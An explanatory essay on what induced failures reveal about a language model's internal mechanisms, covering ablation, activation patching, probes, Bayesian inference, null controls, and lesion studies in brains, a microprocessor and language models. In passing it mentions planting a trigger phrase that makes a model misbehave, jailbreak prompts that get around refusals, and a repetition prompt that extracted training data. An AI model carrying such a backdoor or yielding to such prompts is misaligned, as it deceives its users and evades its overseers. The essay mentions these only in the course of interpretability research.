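# What induced failures show about a model's internal workings, and how to check it

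## Induced failures and known mechanisms: the basic ideas

An induced failure is a wrong, broken or unwanted output that an investigator causes on purpose by changing a system's input, damaging the system or altering its training. Neural network researchers use these failures as evidence about what goes on inside the network, much as a neurologist draws conclusions about the healthy brain from what a patient can no longer do. This approach suits large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers design the training process but don't write the internal procedures it produces.

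In one well-known failure of this kind, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). The model printed the word several hundred times, then drifted into unrelated text that was often nonsense and occasionally copied from its training data. In a related model whose output probabilities are available, the chance of one more repetition dropped from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repeats.

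Several things might have happened inside the model at that point. The instruction, by then hundreds of words back, may have had too little influence on the next word. Training may have discouraged long repetition, or the repetition may have pushed the model's internal values into a range that ordinary text never produces. The output would look much the same in each case. Anyone who picks one of these explanations based on the output is making a failure-based claim, a statement about internal processing inferred from an induced failure.

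To judge such a claim, we need mechanistic ground truth, which is an account of the computation established without relying on the failure in question. An account built from the same failure would agree with the claim even if the claim were wrong. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later proposed a specific internal mechanism for the repeated-word failure.

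### Four ways to make a model fail

The "poem" prompt is an example of unusual input. The investigator gives the unmodified model something that rarely appeared in its training data.

A request that cannot be met also leaves the model unchanged, but here the input can be ordinary. The model fails because no output can satisfy the request. If a user asks for the seahorse emoji and the standard set has none, any emoji the model prints is wrong, and the only good answer is to say that there isn't one.

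To induce a failure by damaging components, the investigator keeps the input normal and switches off part of the network. In small models, for example, researchers have switched off "induction heads", components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and found that the model then made poorer use of earlier text.

With altered training, the investigator intervenes before the model is finished. She might add examples in which a chosen phrase always comes before an unwanted reply, so that the finished model behaves normally until the phrase appears.

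These methods support different conclusions. Unusual inputs and impossible requests leave the model unmodified, though they may put it in conditions where its machinery never normally operates. A damaged model is a different system from the intact one, and its output reflects whatever the remaining parts do without the missing one. With altered training, the investigator may have created the mechanism she then studies, which is a problem if she wants to learn about ordinary models but useful if she wants a known mechanism to check her methods against.

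### What is inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The values at a particular layer and token position are called activations.

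Each layer contains two kinds of components. One kind, attention heads, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, uses them to mix information from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The weights sum to one, so more weight on one position means less on the others.

The second kind is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which consists of many neurons and works on each position separately. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed pattern of numbers to the vector, scaled by the function's output. Attention heads mostly route and combine information, whereas MLPs often transform it or supply stored facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026),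 a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks.

Heads and MLPs both add their output to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. If we leave out some rescaling steps, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k \right),$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector for the token, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ added. Because the contributions simply add up, a researcher can take one of them out, or swap it for another, and let the rest of the computation run on. Most of the tools described below depend on this.

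After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix (the "unembedding") to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities, and the next token is chosen from these. The model then appends that token to the text and runs again. A reply therefore takes many runs, and a wrong token early on becomes part of the input for every later run.

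### Tools for studying the mechanism

Lincroft and colleagues sort the tools into those that read internal activity and those that change it. Reading shows what information is present. To find out which of it the model uses, a researcher has to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

The simplest change is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, or replacing it with a neutral value, and seeing what breaks. The neutral value may be zero or the component's average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the behaviour breaks, it depended on the component, at least for the prompts in the test, but this doesn't show what the component contributed. For example, a component that a model needs to answer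 a question about Rome might store the relevant fact or only detect that the text is in English.

An ablation with little effect is also hard to interpret, because some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30%. The head's effect was still detectable, but the head looked much less important than it was.

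Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves some of its activations, and copies them into a run on a second prompt that differs in one respect. Suppose the prompts are "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the difference between the two landmarks. Copying activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text. A patching result therefore applies only to the pair or pairs of prompts tested.

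The direction of copying matters too, and Heimersheim and Nanda think people underrate this. Copying healthy activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a healthy run tests whether the healthy ones were necessary. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only when A and B both carry the right values. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run then does nothing, because B is still wrong. A researcher who only restored single components would miss both A and B, but corrupting either one in a healthy run would reveal its role. If instead A or B is enough on its own, corrupting one does nothing because the other is still intact, but restoring either one in a corrupted run brings back the right answer. Backup heads are roughly an example of this second case.

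A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which Barez and colleagues illustrate with the sequence A B C A B, where the right continuation is C. At each position, an early head records which token came just before, so the position of C stores the fact that B preceded it. At the second B, a later head (the induction head) attends to the position with that record and raises C's score.

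Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating it, which should destroy the behaviour, and by replacing everything outside it with values from a corrupted run, which should preserve the behaviour. Passing both tests is good evidence that the circuit produces much of the behaviour. It doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest one that would pass, or that no other part of the model produces the same behaviour on other inputs.

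Heads and whole MLPs are fairly coarse units, and single neurons are often hard to interpret because the same neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that respond to an identifiable concept. A common way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few at a time. If strengthening a direction makes the model produce more of the concept, that is some evidence that the model uses the direction. But the network may also represent the same concept elsewhere, and Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may be illusory or have no causal role.

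The logit lens reads a model's internal state without changing it. It applies the unembedding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last, to show which token ranks highest at that point. The results are easy to over-interpret. Intermediate states may not be in the format the unembedding step requires, later layers can change which token ranks first, and information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked token.

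Reading a model's internal state with the logit lens can suggest a different answer from the one the model gives when that state is copied into another prompt. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt was about the Eiffel Tower, and at the word "Tower" the lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. When they copied that state into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, the model answered "Paris".

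Probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations, have a similar weakness. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the activations, but does not show that the model uses it.

### Three grades of ground truth

The strongest kind of ground truth is a mechanism known by design, where people built the computation and have the plans, as with a microprocessor. For transformers, a tool called Tracr converts a human-readable program directly into a network's weights, so the network implements a known algorithm. There is very little doubt about what such systems compute, but *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that findings on these synthetic networks may not carry over to models that learned from data.

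A planted mechanism is one that investigators put into a model through training. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained transformers so that their internal steps matched a circuit chosen in advance. The weakness of this grade is that training towards a mechanism doesn't by itself stop the rest of the network from contributing, so their procedure also penalises any influence on the output from components outside the circuit.

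Planting is often less precise than that. Someone who trains a model to misbehave after a trigger phrase knows the rule connecting the phrase to the behaviour, because she wrote the examples. She doesn't know which heads and neurons carry it out, or whether the model learned exactly her rule or a similar one, such as responding to anything that resembles the phrase. Researchers can therefore use a planted mechanism to check claims about what the model learned to do much more confidently than claims about how it does it.

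The third and least certain grade is a mechanism that researchers discovered by experiment in a model nobody designed to contain it. For ordinary language models, this is usually the only grade available. A discovered mechanism is itself a hypothesis with evidence behind it, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat it as one in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They describe a process in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test them. If a test fails, the researchers revise the hypotheses or the way they divided the network.

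The evidence for a circuit can be strong or weak. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether the circuit beats random sets of components of the same size, and whether it survives a change of random seed or a rewording of the prompts. They also estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, and note that components outside it may handle edge cases. This makes circuits less useful for judging claims about failures, because failures are often edge cases. Researchers usually validate a circuit on a task that the model performs well, so a circuit that explains the right answers may reveal little about the wrong ones. When a claim based on failures conflicts with a discovered circuit, the error may be in the circuit.

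## From a failure to a mechanism: the inference and its test

A failure is evidence for a proposed mechanism only to the extent that rival mechanisms make that failure less likely. If the rivals explain the failure equally well, it gives no reason to prefer the proposed mechanism, even if that mechanism explains it perfectly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise. For two candidate mechanisms A and B and a failure F,

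$$\frac{P(A \mid F)}{P(B \mid F)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(F \mid A)}{P(F \mid B)}.$$

The odds on A after the failure equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the failure under A divided by its probability under B. When this ratio is close to 1, the failure barely changes the odds, however dramatic it looks.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a language model reads a list of colour words and reports how many times "red" appears. It is right on short lists, but its answers are too low when "red" appears more than about twenty times. An investigator considers two possible mechanisms. In the first, a tally, the model keeps a running count, raises it at each "red", and cannot store counts much above twenty. In the second, an estimate, the model's attention heads attend to all the words at the end of the list, and the model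 estimates the number from how much attention falls on "red", without keeping a count. This estimate gets worse as the list gets longer.

Suppose undercounting on long lists has probability 0.8 under the tally and 0.6 under the estimate, and the investigator starts with no preference. Her belief in the tally becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.57.$$

Anyone can reproduce the failure, and the tally explains it well, but it has raised her confidence in the tally only from 50% to 57%. Running the same long lists again won't help, because the model would probably undercount on them under either mechanism.

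She then tries activation patching on short lists, where the model answers correctly. She picks a neutral word halfway through a list and replaces its activations with those from a list that has one extra "red" before that point. If the model keeps a tally, the neutral word's activations encode the count so far, so the final answer should go up by one. If the model estimates, the heads attend to the "red" tokens themselves, so patching a neutral word should change the answer very little. If she gives a rise of one a probability of 0.9 under the tally and 0.1 under the estimate, then seeing that rise moves the odds on the tally from 4:3 to 12:1, or a probability of 0.92.

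She can multiply the ratios only if the two results are independent under each mechanism. That is one reason to patch short lists. On long lists, whatever corrupts the answer might also affect the patching result, and she would then count some of the same evidence twice. The 0.92 also assumes that there are only two possible mechanisms. A third, in which the model counts in batches and stores subtotals, might predict both results as well as the tally does, but she didn't include it in the calculation, so the 0.92 doesn't account for it.

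The details of a failure can be more informative than the fact that it happened. If the model answered exactly 20 on every long list, that result might have a probability of 0.5 under the tally hypothesis and 0.02 under the estimate hypothesis. The likelihood ratio would be 25, compared with 9 for the patching experiment. Real errors are sometimes this regular. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) reports that, for transformers trained on the Collatz sequence (halve an even number, triple an odd one and add one), a small number of predictable cases accounts for about 90% of the errors. Such a pattern narrows down which rule the model follows, but not which components carry it out.

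### Four claims of rising strength

After seeing the undercounting, an investigator might claim any of the following:

1. Something unusual happens inside the model on long lists.
2. A named variable, the running count, is involved in the failure.
3. Particular attention heads cause the failure.
4. The model counts by keeping a running tally in normal operation, including on the short lists it gets right.

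The undercounting alone supports at most the first claim. The model's internal activity differs between any two prompts that lead to different outputs, so even calling that activity "unusual" requires a comparison, for example with equally long lists that the model counts correctly.

To show that a running count is involved, she could train a probe to read the count from the activations and check whether the probe is wrong on the same lists as the model's answer. A match would still be only a correlation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. A probe on one layer may predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request only because an earlier layer encodes another concept that affects both that layer's activations and the refusal.

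It is also hard to name the variable that a component represents. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor". The model is biased if that neuron detects doctors, but not if it detects men. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish these possibilities, but a sentence about a female doctor or a male teacher could.

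To support the claim about particular heads, the investigator has to intervene, ideally by repairing those heads in a failing run and getting the right answer back. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues warn that a successful intervention on a layer doesn't show that the layer is the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate causal relevance from causal role for a similar reason. Because backup heads compensate more on some inputs than on others, the change in output after ablating a head reflects both what that head did and how later components responded.

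The claim about normal operation requires evidence from lists on which the model succeeds, and an account of what each component contributes and how the components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues point out that an algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while the components that implement it change. So a second model might run the same tally in different heads. And someone could find the right heads in the original model but still be wrong about the algorithm those heads run.

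### Objections to the inference

Many mechanisms can produce the same failure, and looking inside the model doesn't necessarily narrow them to one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits replicated one behaviour, one circuit had several possible interpretations, and several algorithms passed causal tests on the same network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives two reasons for this. Inputs and outputs alone often provide too little data to identify one explanation. Interventions provide richer data, but a network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the behaviour, so more than one explanation can pass the tests.

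A claim about a mechanism has to predict better than the serious rivals someone can name, in a case where their predictions differ, but it doesn't have to rule out every conceivable mechanism. To address redundant pathways, the same paper recommends more targeted interventions, such as copying in a specific alternative value where an earlier test only deleted a component. If several explanations survive, the investigator should report all of them. Simplicity can't always decide between them, since two equally simple explanations can be mirror images of each other.

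A failing model may also be doing something it never does in normal operation. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or the string is properly nested. The rules disagree about a string such as "())(", which has two of each but isn't properly nested, because its third symbol has nothing to close. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the strings where the rules disagree, 18 of the one-layer models followed neither rule and classified strings by the first symbol alone. They can't have relied on that shortcut for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong, so it would be a mistake to infer their normal method from these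 failures.

Damaging a model can be equally misleading. When Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but the effects on the unusual strings were substantial. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. The researchers suspect that backup circuits compensate on ordinary strings but become unreliable on unusual ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines the reverse problem of circuits that account for a model's successes but not its errors.

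An investigator can respond by limiting her claim to the failing state, which is often interesting enough. To make a claim about normal operation, she has to first find the mechanism on ordinary inputs and then check whether the same internal variable goes wrong when the model fails.

The third objection concerns selection, because people tend to publish striking failures. In another invented case, a strange output has a 2% chance per prompt under one mechanism and a 1% chance under its rival. If the investigator picks a single prompt beforehand and gets the strange output, the likelihood ratio is 2. If she tries 500 prompts and reports only the strangest result, she had a better than 99% chance of finding one under either mechanism, so the ratio drops to about 1. She can recover the lost information by reporting how many prompts she tried and how many failed, since she should expect about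 ten failures under the first mechanism and about five under the second. Pre-registration, which here means fixing the rule for choosing prompts in advance, is better still. Psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings in their field turned out to be false positives, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it for interpretability.

### How to test a failure-based claim

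Before looking inside the model, the investigator writes down her claim and at least one serious rival. If she waits until she has seen the activations, she can reword the claim to fit them. Writing it down early also exposes claims that only redescribe the failure. For example, "The model gets confused by long lists" has no rival, because it is true of any mechanism that makes the model fail on long lists.

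Next, she derives a prediction that differs between the claim and its rival. Hu and colleagues suggest asking where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and how, and which should stay the same. In the counting example, if the model keeps a tally, patching the neutral word should raise the answer for "red" by exactly one and leave the answer for "blue" unchanged. A patch that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to do both.

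The researcher or a colleague then establishes the mechanism using inputs other than the failures, so that it can serve as ground truth for testing the claim.

Someone other than the investigator should score how well the claims match the mechanism, without knowing which claim belongs to which failure or which answer the investigator hopes for. Claims in ordinary language are loose enough that a scorer who knows the intended answer can easily decide that "loses track of earlier items" matches a tally that runs out of room.

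Finally, she compares the score with a matched null by repeating the whole analysis with the variable of interest removed or scrambled. In a well-known cautionary example from 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many areas without correcting for the number of tests.

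*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on a version of BERT, an older language model, whose weights were entirely random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict to some extent whether a sentence was positive or negative. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can use those differences. A probe on a trained model should therefore beat the same probe on a random network, as well as chance.

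Failure-based claims need the same comparison. In another invented example, an investigator reads transcripts of failures from 40 models whose mechanisms are known. She writes one claim about each model, and a blind scorer upholds 26 of the 40. She then shuffles the transcripts, so that each model gets a claim drawn from another model's failures, and the scorer upholds 22 of 40. Most of the original success evidently didn't depend on reading the right transcript. The claims may be vague, the models may resemble one another, or the scorer may be lenient. The difference of four claims is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be luck.

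A single shuffle gives a noisy result, so the investigator should repeat it. With 20 shuffles, the smallest p-value she can report is 1/21, or just under 0.05, and only if the real score beats all of them. The right null depends on the claim. She can use random weights to test whether the result depends on anything the model learned, or shuffled transcripts to test whether it depends on the particular failures.

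### Predicting failures from a known mechanism

The reverse test starts with a mechanism and uses it to predict which new inputs will make the model fail. It handles selection quite well because the investigator commits to her predictions before she knows which answers are wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability should produce such predictions if people are to use it to evaluate models.

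Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. They used ordinary prompts to locate internal variables that the model computes when it reaches a right answer. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits, so a relevant variable is whether the price is above the lower limit. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency symbol, the spelling or the wording of the prompt, and predicted which answers would be wrong.

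Their best method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable's value from a new prompt into several ordinary prompts that the model answers correctly. If the copied value changes the answers as the mechanism predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly, and the method predicts a correct answer to the new prompt. Otherwise, it predicts an error. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

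Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. In the price task, a probe on the last token of the prompt, trained to recognise correct answers, scored 0.955 on ordinary prompts but only 0.627 after the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.907 on ordinary prompts and 0.856 after the change. The probe had apparently learned signals that correlated with correct answers when prices were in dollars, while the simulation tested a variable that the model uses to produce the answer.

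The method works only if someone already knows the mechanism reasonably well. It gained little on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where the questions share little except their format. It also predicts that an answer will be wrong but not what the wrong answer will be, which falls short of explaining the error. A component can also be essential to a behaviour without contributing to its failures. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

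Li and colleagues used only ordinary strings to try to predict which rule each of their parentheses models would apply to strings where the rules disagree. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, distinguish positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. A model that checks nesting would plausibly have such a head. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head gave the nesting rule's answer on most of the strings where the rules disagree. Only 68% of the models that behaved this way had such a head, so this method missed the rest.

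On a random selection of unseen models, the training settings alone (the number of layers and the strength of a penalty on large weights) scored 0.95, higher than the heads' 0.85, on the same kind of ranking score as before. But when the researchers held out every model with a particular combination of settings, the settings' score fell to 0.54, roughly the level of guessing, while the heads still scored 0.73. A similar sign worked in a second group of 79 models, which turned English statements into questions.

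Ablation then showed that only some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule supported it. Others worked against it, and models followed the rule more closely without them. In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed almost nothing. The heads reliably predicted a rule that many of them didn't implement, so a successful prediction can support a claim about which rule a model follows without supporting one about which components implement it. The approach also required many similar models to compare, which someone studying a single chatbot doesn't have.

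Both studies used fairly simple tasks, whereas *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad mathematics, with 30 unpublished test problems. Entrants must predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it, using the model's behaviour and internal activity. In the organisers' first trials on a sample set, a probe on internal activations was right 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time, but it did not identify a mechanism.

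## Damaging a system whose design is known

Neuropsychologists inferred mechanisms from failures long before anyone did so with language models. They study patients whose brain damage has impaired one ability and spared another, to work out which separate parts the normal mind has. *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986) states the assumption behind this method, which is that the damaged system works as it did before except for a local change. If the rest of the brain reorganises after the injury, the patient's errors partly reflect the new arrangement.

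### Dissociations and separate parts

In a dissociation, one ability fails while another is spared. A single patient with a dissociation is weak evidence that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain, because the failed task may be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern.

*Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes two patients with different reading problems. Patient KT could read all the regular words and made-up words in the test, but only 47% of irregular words (like "pint", which doesn't rhyme with "mint"). Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. The difficulty of the words alone can't explain both patients. A natural explanation is that the brain has one route that stores whole words and another that applies spelling rules, and that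 KT lost the use of the first and WB the second.

Some double dissociations are less convincing. Suppose patient A scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while patient B scores 20% and 40%. A does better on task 1 than on task 2, and B does the opposite, but A outscores B on both. Damage to a single shared resource could produce this pattern if performance on task 1 stays high under light damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To avoid it, researchers need two patients who each outperform the other on one of the tasks.

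Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, raised a more serious objection. He trained a neural network to map a word's spelling to its meaning, and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the extra features let the network make better use of its recurrent connections, which feed activity back through the network, when processing concrete words. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections, which carry activity from spelling towards meaning. Damaging the feed-forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, and damaging the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. The network has no separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although the usual reasoning would lead researchers to infer them from these results.

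Plaut also found that random damage to the same pathway could produce either deficit, depending on which connections it hit. This creates a selection problem, since neuropsychologists pay most attention to the patients with the most selective deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network with only one mechanism and attributes them to the two tails of a bell curve of performance.

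Bullinaria defends a narrower version of the traditional inference. Some early counterexamples came from very small networks, in which a single neuron can act as a module. In larger networks that spread each task over all their units, he and Chater found only single dissociations, with irregular words failing before regular ones. Irregular words fail first because regular words reinforce one another during learning. Practice on "dint" also improves "tint", whereas practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Bullinaria thinks his disagreement with Plaut is mostly about terminology. Plaut's two pathways do make different contributions, so the double dissociation was a sign of real specialisation, but it would be a mistake to label the pathways "abstract" and "concrete".

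Bullinaria obtained a strong double dissociation in a system without modules by comparing common irregular words with rare regular ones. Frequency and regularity both protect a word against damage, so an experimenter who doesn't control for frequency could mistake its effect for evidence of a separate mechanism.

Some evidence also counts against Caramazza's assumption. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it, as a rough model of recovery. Immediately after the damage, the network read rare irregular words only slightly worse than its performance on other words would predict. Retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. Defenders of the assumption reply that a brain can rewire itself without changing the procedures it uses to read or speak. That may be true, but we can't tell from a patient's errors alone whether the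 brain has done so.

Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't reliable as a general principle, and researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence. This seems right, and many defenders would accept it, since they regard a double dissociation as ordinary evidence rather than proof. The same caution applies to language models, where a dissociation between number formats proved misleading.

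### The Donkey Kong transistor

Nobody has the plans of a brain, so these arguments are hard to settle with patients. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a machine that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers used this chip, and Atari's game console used a nearly identical one. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 main transistors, accurately enough to run Atari games in simulation.

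Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as three behaviours. The simulation was too slow to play and had no working joystick, so the chip only had to start each game. They lesioned the chip by forcing one transistor at a time permanently "on", although they describe this as removing transistors. They counted a behaviour as lost if the chip never drew the game's first frame.

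| Games lost | Transistors | Share of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| None | 1,565 | 45% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

For 186 transistors, a lesion stopped only one of the three games. When that game is Donkey Kong, it is tempting to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Together with a transistor whose lesion stops only Space Invaders, it would form a double dissociation.

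Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to small circuits that do simple things, such as adding two binary digits, and any program can use those circuits. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong subtracts before its first frame. A fault in a transistor needed only for subtraction would then stop only Donkey Kong. Testing a fourth game that also subtracts before its first frame would show that the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong.

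The lesion shows that the game doesn't start with that transistor stuck on, but it doesn't show what the transistor does. This is the gap between causal relevance and causal role that Hu and colleagues describe. The 1,565 harmless lesions are just as easy to misread. Some of those transistors may do work that none of the three games needs before its first frame. Others may already be on whenever it matters, so forcing them on changes nothing.

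An engineer would instead explain that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Those parts then change a stored value or communicate with the outside. One of them, the arithmetic unit, adds numbers with a row of one-bit adders. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. The lesions revealed none of this. A list of the transistors that each game needs doesn't show which of them form an adder, or even that the chip adds.

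Other standard neuroscience methods also gave misleading results. The switching rates of some transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual neuron might respond to light. But Jonas and Kording knew from the design that the five transistors they displayed had no direct connection with brightness.

Brains are noisy and redundant, and they evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 microprocessor in a few years. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from one to the other. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows the experimenter to disable any part cleanly. They concede that a large mammal's brain is much more specialised than the processor, which should make lesions more informative in the brain.

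The games were also poor tests because starting any of them involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording accept this too, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. If some transistors were necessary for adding two numbers but not for copying one, an experimenter could get quite close to finding the adder. But someone who knows nothing about the design would have no particular reason to choose those two tasks unless she already suspected that the chip contained an adder.

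### Lesioned language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion parameters. Their measure of failure was much more detailed than whether a game starts. They borrowed it from the diagnosis of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage.

Each lesion set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero, or all of them. The lesions covered seven kinds of matrix. Four belong to attention. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and writes to the residual stream. The other three, called gate, up and down, belong to the MLP.

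Twenty prompts tested the damaged models' ability to produce connected text, understand words and sentences, or repeat something. The 2,528 lesions yielded 112,426 outputs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each output for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test adapted from a clinical one. Members of the team had earlier validated Gemini's scoring against that of human experts on 561 texts.

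When asked to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl, a Gemma model without the key weights in layer 12 kept repeating "The boy is pushing the girl". Without the gate weights in its first layer, the model repeated only the word "the".

MLP damage caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, and attention damage in 56.8%. The mixture of symptoms also differed, with MLP damage more often causing unclear meaning, stock phrases and text that drifted off the topic. Roll and colleagues treated each mixture as a list of 21 symptom rates and measured the distance between the two lists (the square root of the summed squared differences). It was 3.73 percentage points overall, and 8.05 when the lesion removed an entire matrix. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffled the MLP and attention labels within each combination of model, layer and severity. Shuffling very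 rarely produced a distance as large as the real one (p = 0.0002).

The type of damage affects the type of failure, but the details are less certain. Roll and colleagues say that attention damage particularly harms fluency and phonology, which in written text means the forms of words. Yet in their own paired comparison, false starts, which they class as a fluency symptom, were about one percentage point more common after MLP damage. The choice of weights to remove also matters a lot. In a check on 480 Gemma responses, the distance between key damage and MLP damage was 0.173, compared with 0.135 between different random lesions of the same component.

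Problems with meaning and grammar were also most common after damage to early layers, while problems with fluency and word forms peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Roll and colleagues speculate that later layers may handle the details of putting an already planned message into text. But phonological symptoms occurred at an average rate of only 0.2%, so that part of the pattern is based on few outputs. In a model with seven billion parameters, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and MLPs returned only when Roll and colleagues damaged several layers at once.

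Earlier studies had reported that lesioned language models reproduce recognised types of human aphasia. To test this, Roll and colleagues applied the same scoring to 6,000 human language samples, most of them from people with aphasia. They found some resemblance but much larger differences. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human samples and 0.3% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% and 43.4%. In a subset scored by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, compared with none of 255 texts from models. The comparison of repetition loops is somewhat unfair because the models always produced the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

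Roll and colleagues call a lesion profile a stress test of the model's behaviour and don't treat it as a description of what the damaged component normally does. They don't claim that the models have aphasia or that any component corresponds to a brain region. But they do infer that attention and MLPs have different functions, and that human aphasia reflects the organisation of the human brain more than the structure of language.

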